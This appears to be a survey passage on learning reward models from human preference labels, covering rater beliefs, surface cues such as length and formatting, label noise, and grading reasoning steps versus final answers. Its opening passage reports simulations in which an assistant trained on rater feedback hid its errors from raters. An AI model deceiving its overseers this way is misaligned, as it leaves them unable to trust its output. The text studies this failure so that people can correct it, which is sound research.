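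The ambiguity sometimes disappears, and then modelling the rater's beliefs can recover her values. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings. Training that modelled the rater's beliefs found the optimal policy in three of them, while standard training found it in none. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted some remaining ambiguity there too.

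Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent a belief as a list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each one is present, rather than as probabilities over whole histories, which people do not really assign. They mention an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand stopped in front of a ball, and evaluators watching on video sometimes thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. Developers who knew about this mistake could reward grasping instead of hovering.

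Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if weighted sums of the rater's believed feature lists can produce every combination of features that can really occur. The 80 pairs in the invented dataset fail a similar test because each has a feature difference of (1, 1), and no multiple of (1, 1) equals (1, −1), the difference for a conflict pair. It is hard in practice to find out what raters believe, and Lang and Forré offer only a preliminary proposal for using AI models to do so.

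### Beliefs about what the system can do

A rater may see everything in a video clip and still base her choice on something outside it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one car takes a short road along a cliff edge and another takes a longer, safer route. A rater will prefer the cliff road if she expects the trained car to drive perfectly, and the longer route if she expects it to make mistakes.

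In their theory, the rater judges each action by how well things would turn out if the agent she imagines took over afterwards. The ideal belief is the one that leads to the best trained policy, and it may not be a belief in a perfect agent. In a simplified setting with noiseless verdicts on single steps, they prove that if a mistaken belief makes the rater misjudge the value of one action by $\delta$, the trained policy loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return, where $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much future rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of one point can reduce expected return by up to ten points.

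One test of the idea used a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without stepping onto cliff squares. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels from a simulated rater who knew this led to an average return of −7.36. Labels from a rater who assumed perfect control led to −8.45, because the agent learned to walk too close to the cliffs. The accurate belief usually led to the best return, but when the agent moved at random only 10% of the time, assuming perfect control led to 3.11, compared with 1.47 for the accurate belief.

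Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs influence real people. They recruited 259 participants for three groups and, after attention checks and balancing, analysed 46 from each. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in every clip, but in each pair it drove quickly in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015).

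The effect was small, and the group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. Still, the two videos led people to judge the same kinds of clips differently, and a verdict does not record what the rater expects of the car. A reward model trained on the cautious labels could learn that slow driving is better in general, when the raters meant only that it is better for an unreliable car. It would then still score slow driving higher after the car improved.

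### Whether enough correct labels make reasons unnecessary

In the 100-pair example, 20 correct verdicts on conflict pairs were enough to make the model rely mainly on accuracy. In principle, then, developers can ignore reasons if they collect enough varied, correct labels. Lang and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and colleagues (2023) that, if raters see everything and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, their choice probabilities across all possible pairs determine the value of every history up to a constant. Reasons could then add nothing to what the reward model learns about those values.

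No real dataset covers all possible pairs, so a reward model must generalise from the features of the pairs it has. As *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, the choice of pairs determines which distinctions the model can learn. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use ideas from causal inference to set out when labels are enough. The features must capture everything that affects the rater's judgement, and every combination of them must have some chance of appearing.

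To learn preferences correctly from verdicts, a reward model must account for anything about the rater that influences both the pairs she sees and how she judges them. Such influences can easily arise when chat users write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask technical questions and may also prefer technical answers. A model trained on their verdicts could wrongly learn that everyone who asks a technical question prefers a technical answer.

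Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested what happens when some combinations of features are rare. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses with scores for truthfulness and instruction following, and created preference labels from a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction following at three quarters. They then varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training pairs.

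| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The labels followed the intended formula throughout, so mistaken reasons cannot explain the decline. In UltraFeedback as a whole, the correlation is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a model with unlimited data could in principle identify the right formula here, because every combination still occurs. With limited data, the model sees too few of the pairs that separate the two qualities.

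Collecting more pairs with the same mix helps, but it may not remove the reward model's reliance on a cue. In the 100-pair example, increasing the number of pairs tenfold in the same proportions, with all of them judged by accuracy, would raise the accuracy weight from 3.19 to 5.06. The accurate response would then win 99% of conflict pairs. But the length weight would also rise slightly, from 0.54 to 0.58.

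*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general result from a simplified model of direct preference optimisation. In that model, real quality alone determines the preferences, yet reliance on a cue can persist even with unlimited data. This can happen because winners have more of the cue on average, or because differences in the cue correlate with differences in quality. Both depend on the mix of pairs, so adding more pairs from the same source does not change them.

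The problem is worst when quality and the cue always occur together. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on simulated robot tasks that involved handling the larger of two cubes. For each task, the larger cube was always the same colour in training, and every label was correct. On the picking task, a standard Bradley–Terry model scored 98% on pairs like its training data but 54% when the researchers swapped the colours. A version that used camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so it was ranking pairs mostly by colour.

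Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 only slightly improved models trained on verdicts alone, while adding stated reasons helped considerably. But the standard model did not fail on every task. On a pushing task, the version without camera images still scored 98.7% after the colour swap, even though colour and size had matched perfectly in training. Correct labels can therefore produce the right model when the right feature happens to be easier for the network to learn.

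A reward model can also do well on held-out pairs and still produce a bad policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each, with labels generated from the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

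| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification. In their experiments it often came from causal confusion, where the learned reward depends on features that accompany success in the training data without causing it. In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so it gave even higher scores when the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

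The data were probably less varied than the number of comparisons suggests, since the 52,326 pairs could have come from as few as 324 distinct robot movements. The held-out pairs came from other movements generated in the same way, so they didn't test what would happen behind the patient's head. Policy training did test this, because it favours whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that no rater has compared with anything.

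More varied data might have prevented the feeding failure, but the itch-scratching failure was harder to fix. Tien and colleagues tried adding data, using larger models, perfecting the labels and removing irrelevant features, and the learned reward still failed. Performance improved greatly when they gave the reward model an explicit signal of whether the robot had scratched the itch. The original inputs already contained enough information to work this out, but the model had not learned to combine them.

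Correct labels are therefore enough when raters can see what matters, the pairs separate quality from each misleading cue, the model can learn the relevant features, and the labels cover the kinds of behaviour that the policy will produce during training. When developers already suspect a particular cue, they can often use pairs that separate it from quality, without asking anyone for reasons.

Moya and colleagues do this with ties, pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the suspected cue. They train the model to treat the two responses as equal, which pushes the cue's weight towards zero. Adding 20 ties in which only length differs to the 80 pairs in the invented dataset would give an accuracy weight of 2.83 and a length weight of 0.48. The accurate response would then win 91% of conflict pairs, almost as many as with 20 correctly labelled conflict pairs.

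*Patterning in Practice* (2026) instead reweights existing training pairs. It estimates how giving each pair more weight would affect the model's results on a benchmark, then retrains on the reweighted data. This also works without recorded reasons, but it needs a benchmark that already separates the cue from quality.

These methods are less useful against a cue nobody has thought of. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several correlated cues, correcting for one can increase the influence of the others. If long responses also tend to contain more bullet points, a model that no longer rewards length may still reward bullet points. Written reasons could alert developers to a cue they had missed, but only if raters know what swayed them. Wu's participants often gave reasons for choosing a response they had rejected.

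## Length, formatting and other surface cues in preference data

Researchers in natural language inference (NLI) faced correct labels paired with misleading cues before most work on reward models for chatbots. Each NLI item pairs one sentence, the premise, with another, the hypothesis. To build SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, crowdworkers read photo captions and wrote three hypotheses for each: one true, one false and one neutral (left open by the caption).

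In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67%, although without the premises it should have done little better than 34%, the score for always guessing the most common label. The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses had taken shortcuts that gave the labels away. They often contradicted a caption by adding a negation, and they made a hypothesis neutral by inventing a purpose. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the neutral hypothesis was that she was selling them to help provide for her family.

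Such giveaways are called annotation artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the artifacts don't make any individual label wrong, since the caption does leave the woman's motives open. The problem is the mix of examples, as with the 80 pairs in which the accurate response was always longer. Deleting the examples that are easy to guess may not help. If researchers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word appears mostly in the other two classes and becomes a new giveaway.

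Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their hypothesis-only model did clearly better than always guessing the most common label on six of them.

Partial-input tests hide part of the input and check whether a model can still predict the label. A high score shows that a model could ignore the hidden part, but not that a model given the full input does ignore it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited the context in 600 examples so that the correct label changed, but left unchanged the sentence that hinted at the original label. A model trained on the original data with full inputs was right at least 75% of the time on seven of the eight kinds of edit, and 42% on the other.

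A low score from a model that sees only part of the input can also mislead, because some patterns appear only when both parts are visible. In one group of examples from *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), the premise always mentions a camera, the hypothesis always mentions a child crying, and the label is always "contradiction".

A more direct test uses cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models labelled a hypothesis true whenever all its words appeared in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The models' training data contained 2,158 examples that fitted the shortcut and only 261 that contradicted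 it. Four models mostly scored below 10% on new sentences where this shortcut or two related ones failed, while guessing would have scored 50%. Adding similar sentences to the training data reduced the problem.

### Scoring responses without the question

Hiding the user's question from a reward model is equivalent to hiding the premise. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tried this with reward models for mathematics, which learn from labels of correctness instead of human preferences. In one test, a language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. Across four benchmarks, the picked solutions were right 66.5% of the time when the reward model was given the question and 66.1% when it wasn't. Without any picking, accuracy was 64.4%.

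The reward model did respond to the question, though. Its scores changed more when the researchers supplied the wrong question or altered the numbers in the right one than when they removed the question. A written solution also usually repeats much of the problem, so a reader can often judge it without seeing the question.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) predicted which of two chat responses people preferred from numerical summaries of the responses. Adding the prompt didn't improve the predictions. They suggest that responses often imply the important details of the prompt, as when one begins by mentioning a trip to Rome for under $1,000.

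*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) defines an artifact as anything that affects the verdict but depends only on the responses, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. If the longer response wins in 80% of pairs, a model can reach 80% accuracy by always picking it. Another way to test for reliance on artifacts is to replace the prompt with an unrelated one. A model that still strongly prefers one response can't be judging how well it answers the prompt.

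One method adds training data by borrowing responses from other prompts. It labels a response written for the prompt as better than a borrowed one, and two borrowed responses as a tie. Some of the borrowed responses were preferred for their original prompts, so bold type and bullet points now appear among the losing responses too. The method raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 80.6% to 84.2%.

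The definition is too broad, because some real qualities also depend only on the response. A false statement about the boiling point of water is false under any prompt, but if it and a true statement were both borrowed, this method would label them a tie.

### Which features raters reward

Movva and colleagues looked for cues without specifying them in advance, whereas the tests so far start from a suspected cue or hide part of the input. They represented each response in a pair as a list of numbers, subtracted one list from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, on the differences. The network learned 32 features and described each pair using about four of them. A language model then described each feature in plain English. Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

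They applied the method to seven preference datasets. The table shows some results for LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots; Community Alignment, which contains conversations about values; HH-RLHF; and a collection of Reddit posts.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
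| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Preferences differed between datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF, so developers who mix datasets may be training on contradictory preferences.

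The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so the results don't show how formatting compares with accuracy. The results also can't show that a feature caused anyone's choice. Raters might have preferred responses with lists because those responses were also better organised. But Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn to reward a feature whether or not it caused the choice.

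An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), also turns preference data into readable principles that people can check for bias, but does so by prompting language models. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences with their own method.

### Adding one cue at a time

To find out whether a reward model relies on a cue, researchers need pairs of responses that differ in that cue and little else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by having GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite its answer to add a cue, and then rewrite that version to remove the cue. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would affect both.

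They tested five cues with 100 questions each:

- length, such as padding a short answer with redundant phrases
- structure, meaning lists instead of prose
- jargon, such as "hemodynamic homeostasis" in an answer about healthy blood pressure
- sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many general claims instead of a few specific ones

Three people judged each pair, and the majority view counted as the human preference. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required specialist knowledge. They then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset.

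The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. Across all five cues, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The human judges also disagreed with each other, most often about length, so some of the models' disagreement with the majority reflects how hard the pairs were to judge.

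The result was different for lists. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people chose it at a roughly similar rate, and the models and people disagreed on only about one pair in seven. A strong preference for a cue therefore doesn't by itself show that a reward model has gone wrong.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the cues in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response had a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that the reward models magnify small imbalances like these.

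Some of these preferences may come from the language model a reward model is built on, rather than from the labels. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models tend to rank text from their underlying language model slightly higher than other reward models do, even when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. Cleaner labels alone might therefore not remove such preferences.

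### Retraining on altered pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, training them on deliberately altered copies of existing examples. They took training pairs in which neither response had the cue, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. This produced 500 to 1,000 new pairs for each cue, all of them conflict pairs because only the rejected response had the cue.

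The table shows the changes after retraining in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the second column of results.

| Cue | Preference for the version with the cue | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

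After retraining, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The models chose long responses less often, but there is no clear evidence that they got better at telling when people wanted long ones.

The results for lists and sycophancy may have become slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, since the original models favoured lists about as much as people did and favoured sycophancy less. Overcorrection is likely because the cue was added only to the losing responses in the new pairs, so a model can learn to penalise it instead of ignoring it. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues avoid this by using ties between equally good responses that differ only in the suspected cue, which push the cue's weight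 towards zero but not below it.

### Separating style from substance

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* varied style while trying to keep the substance constant, whereas *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varied both. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, and each response comes in three styles: short text, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. In most of the benchmark, the same language model wrote both responses, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognising the style of a stronger model.

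For one prompt about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct response saying that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the response wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66.

Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

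| Group | Styles compared | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The correct response is more detailed or more formatted | 3 |
| Normal | Both responses have the same style | 3 |
| Hard | The incorrect response is more detailed or more formatted | 3 |

The hard comparisons are conflict pairs. When the benchmark came out in October 2024, Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models at the time, averaged about 70% overall but 46.6% on the hard comparisons, where guessing would have given 50%. An overall average can therefore hide how often a reward model prefers a well-presented mistake.

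The benchmark does not control length perfectly. In the chat questions, detailed plain-text responses average 351 tokens (words or pieces of words) when correct and 406 when incorrect. Even some of the normal comparisons therefore slightly favor a model that gives longer responses lower scores.

### What happens when labels are wrong

These studies all concern cues that can mislead a reward model even when its training labels are correct. Wu instead studied wrong labels, by randomly flipping some of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF. He then trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about two billion) as reward models on the altered data.

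Reversing preference labels reduced the reward margin, which is the average score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, much more than it reduced accuracy. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the margin for DeBERTa, and reversing about 33% halved it for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

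The Bradley–Terry formula explains the difference. Suppose raters prefer response A with probability $p$, and a share $s$ of the labels is then reversed at random. The share of labels favouring A becomes

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

If 80% of labels favor response A over response B and 30% of all the labels are then reversed at random, 62% will favor A. The score difference that fits the labels falls from $\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39$ to $\ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.49$. A still scores higher, so an accuracy check would not detect the change. Reversing 22% of the labels would halve the original score difference, and A would score higher as long as fewer than half were reversed.

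As more labels were reversed, the scores followed length more closely. The Pearson correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. With half reversed, it fell to 0.15, but the rank correlation reached 0.39. Wu's summary compares 0.16 with 0.39, which overstates the growth because they are different measures. Labels reversed half the time carry no information about which response is better or longer, so the tendency to rank by length probably came from somewhere else, such as the underlying language model.

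The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest score differences or those with the smallest. Reversing the pairs with the largest differences changed which response DeBERTa scored higher in 23% of test pairs, compared with 40% for the closest pairs. Raters are also most likely to guess or rely on a cue when pairs are close.

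Finally, Wu used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels reversed, the chosen responses scored no better than random ones on a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the damaged model's scores for its chosen responses kept rising as it had more to choose from.

Wu reversed labels to make them wrong, so the experiment does not measure the effect of correct labels given for bad reasons. Such labels wouldn't shrink the margin in the same way. If a rater always picks the longer response, a reward model can fit those labels with a large margin. A developer who watched for a falling margin would notice random mistakes but could miss the rater's habit of choosing longer responses.

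The experiment still shows that a reward model can change considerably with little change in its accuracy, as on the 80 ordinary pairs in the 100-pair example. But Wu's reversals were random, whereas the mistakes of a rater with a bad reason all favour the same cue, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage those mistakes would do.

### Preferences and artifacts

Developers shouldn't try to make reward models indifferent to length and formatting, because people often have good reasons to care about them. A preference for a cue is legitimate when people want the cue for its own sake, and an artifact when the cue only happens to accompany what they want. The altered pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* help separate the two. People usually still chose the response with a list when little else differed, but usually rejected the one with added length.

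The better style also depends on the request. *RMGAP* (2026) tests reward models with prompts that call for a particular style. In one example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants legal precision, while a longer, chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored style would have no good way to choose between them. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a newer model than the one in the *RM-Bench* results, scored about 70% on this benchmark.

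In the Community Alignment dataset, responses in paragraphs lost heavily overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred them to lists. A reward model that scores formatting the same way for everyone will mispredict those annotators' preferences.

Users can also sincerely prefer responses that developers don't want to reinforce. Many of the refusals that LMArena users voted against were correct responses to toxic requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in *RewardBench 2* rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. The original labels recorded what users wanted, so reversing them was a decision about how the AI should behave, not a correction of raters' mistakes.

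Raters can have a good reason for a verdict that teaches the reward model something false. The Community Alignment annotators strongly disfavoured responses that emphasised sustainability, although 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. A reward model trained on these verdicts could learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even when a user asks how to travel with less harm to the environment.

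## Grading the steps or only the answer

A preference label doesn't record the rater's reasons, but a grader can check the reasoning in a worked solution to a maths problem line by line. Much of the evidence on how often correct answers come with bad reasoning is therefore from mathematics.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem in which Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The question is how many masks he uses every two days. A language model correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get the right answer, 12. Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks, while process supervision marks the second step as wrong.

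A grader can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as rejecting the mask solution because it is too short. Rationale supervision, rather than process supervision, is meant to correct this.

The written steps also may not show how the model reached its answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of the reasoning may happen inside the neural network. A tidy solution could therefore leave out the real basis for the answer, like the explanation the Everest rater wrote after choosing by length.

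### The arithmetic of lucky answers

Suppose a solver reasons soundly with probability $q$ and is always right when it does. When its reasoning is unsound, it lands on one of $k$ possible answers at random, so it is right with probability $1/k$. The share of its correct answers that rest on unsound reasoning is then

$$\frac{(1-q)/k}{q + (1-q)/k}$$

| Probability of sound reasoning | 2 possible answers | 4 possible answers | 1,000 possible answers |
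|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 3% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 14% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 50% | 0.4% |

A preference label without ties has two possible answers. With $q = 0.6$, a quarter of the correct labels are lucky guesses, as they were for the rater who guessed on 40 of 100 pairs. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess should almost never be correct. In their paper on natural language feedback, Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast. Mismatches between answer and reasoning were very rare in mathematics but frequent when models compared two responses.

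Multiple-choice questions fall in between. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model answering a question about two pairs of magnets misread two south poles facing each other as a north pole facing a south pole, but still picked the right option.

The formula's weakest assumption is that unsound reasoning is right only as often as a random guess. A more general version replaces $1/k$ with $h$, the probability that unsound reasoning gives the right answer. If the longer response is better in 80% of pairs, a rater who falls back on picking the longer one has $h = 0.8$ instead of 0.5. With $q = 0.6$, the unsound share of her correct labels rises from 25% to 35%.

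In mathematics, too, $h$ can be far above $1/k$, because some errors don't affect the answer. In one problem from *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), Jo is on page 90 of a 210-page book and was on page 60 an hour ago. The model calculated that she had read 60 − 90 = −30 pages, dropped the minus sign without comment, and correctly concluded that she needed four more hours to finish.

A model may also have seen the answer before. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a small model answer each problem without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On an AIME problem, 64 different random guesses would include the correct answer 6.4% of the time. Mang and colleagues think memorisation probably contributed,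 though they did not trace the answers to the model's training data.

The formula also leaves out sound reasoning that ends with a small mistake. It treats every solution as either sound or unsound, but a ten-step solution with one harmless mistake doesn't fit neatly into either group.

### Early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For outcome supervision, the model repeatedly generated many solutions to each problem and trained on the ones with the right final answer. For process supervision, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

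At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem. The researchers chose one either by majority vote on the answer or with a reward model. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer, while a process reward model predicts whether the steps so far are correct. Human raters then looked for mistakes in solutions with correct answers.

| Training | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a flawed step |
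|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, training on answers alone and training on human-written solutions produced almost the same number of wrong answers, but the model trained on answers alone more often reached correct answers through flawed steps. The size of that gap is uncertain because raters often disagreed. If both raters had to find a mistake, 7.9% of the correct answers from the model trained on answers alone had flawed steps, compared with 4.8% for the model trained on human-written solutions. If one rater was enough, the shares were 31.7% and 18.0%.

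Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with human labels of the steps more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold in other domains, where bad reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer.

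Lightman and colleagues (2023) tested harder problems, from the MATH competition dataset, and found that process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative sample of the problems. They also released PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human step labels. That is about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues used for their process reward model, so the difference between the two studies' results could come from the amount of data as well as the difficulty of the problems.

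### Flawed steps behind correct answers

Difficulty affects how often correct answers come with flawed steps. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues collected solutions from 12 open models and asked people with doctoral-level mathematical training to find the first mistake, if any, in each. The table covers only solutions with correct final answers.

| Problems | Correct answers checked | Share with a flawed step |
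|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 500 | 51.8% |

Random luck can't plausibly explain the last figure. If unsound solutions reached the right answer one time in 1,000, a flawed share of 51.8% would mean that the models answered only about two problems in 1,000 correctly.

This is partly because the annotators counted missing justifications as errors, so some of these solutions were incomplete rather than false. Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30% of all solutions because three annotators could not agree on the first error, so the remaining solutions may be easier to judge than typical ones.

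Mang and colleagues sorted the faults in solutions that reached the correct answer, all from a small model trained only on final answers. The most common fault, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. In 22 cases, a bad method gave the right number by coincidence, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In another 21, which the researchers call miracle steps, the right result suddenly appeared after confused or invalid working. The correct answer was among the model's 64 most likely direct answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults.

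Larger models made such mistakes too. On 32 questions that the small model had only ever answered correctly through flawed reasoning, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 also had flawed reasoning. Because the researchers selected the questions this way, these figures don't show how often the models reason badly on ordinary problems.

Training on answers alone may not reduce the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked a seven-billion-parameter model during training and used another language model to check its reasoning. The model solved more problems as training went on, but about 30% of its correct answers came from flawed reasoning throughout.

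Ding and colleagues then tried treating these flawed solutions as wrong. The model improved more slowly at first but ended up better at AIME problems. They concluded that flawed solutions help a weak model improve at first but later limit its progress. Their final method gives 1 point for a correct and sound solution, 0 for a correct but flawed one, and −1 for a wrong answer.

Mang and colleagues instead graded each solution against a rubric written for that problem. They counted an AIME problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and sound working. The rubric-trained model solved 62.6% by this standard, compared with 26.7% for a model trained on answers alone. When only the final answer had to be right, the figures were 83.9% and 57.9%. Grading the working therefore narrowed the gap between the two standards from 31.2 to 21.3 percentage points. The number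 of miracle steps also fell by 71%.

A flawed step does not always undermine the argument for the answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined solutions to 79 difficult physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained a reasoning error, but the argument for the answer failed in only two. In the other 22, the model later corrected the error or never used it, the error was in a side remark, or the answer didn't depend on the faulty calculation.

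One of the two failures involved a violin with a mute on its bridge. The question was whether a resonance frequency would go up or down. The model answered "down" and gave the reason that the amplitude would decrease, which is a different quantity. The answer was correct, but the frequency goes down because the mute adds mass.

Two failures are too few to estimate a general rate, but they suggest that the ProcessBench percentages, which count any solution with a flawed step, may greatly overstate how often a correct answer is luck.

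### Proofs and the people who mark them

A proof consists of its steps, so developers can't train a model to write proofs by checking a final number. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and accept flawed proofs as valid. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human graders checked 1,860 steps in solutions to open-ended problems and marked 58% as correct. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models graded, got more than half its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

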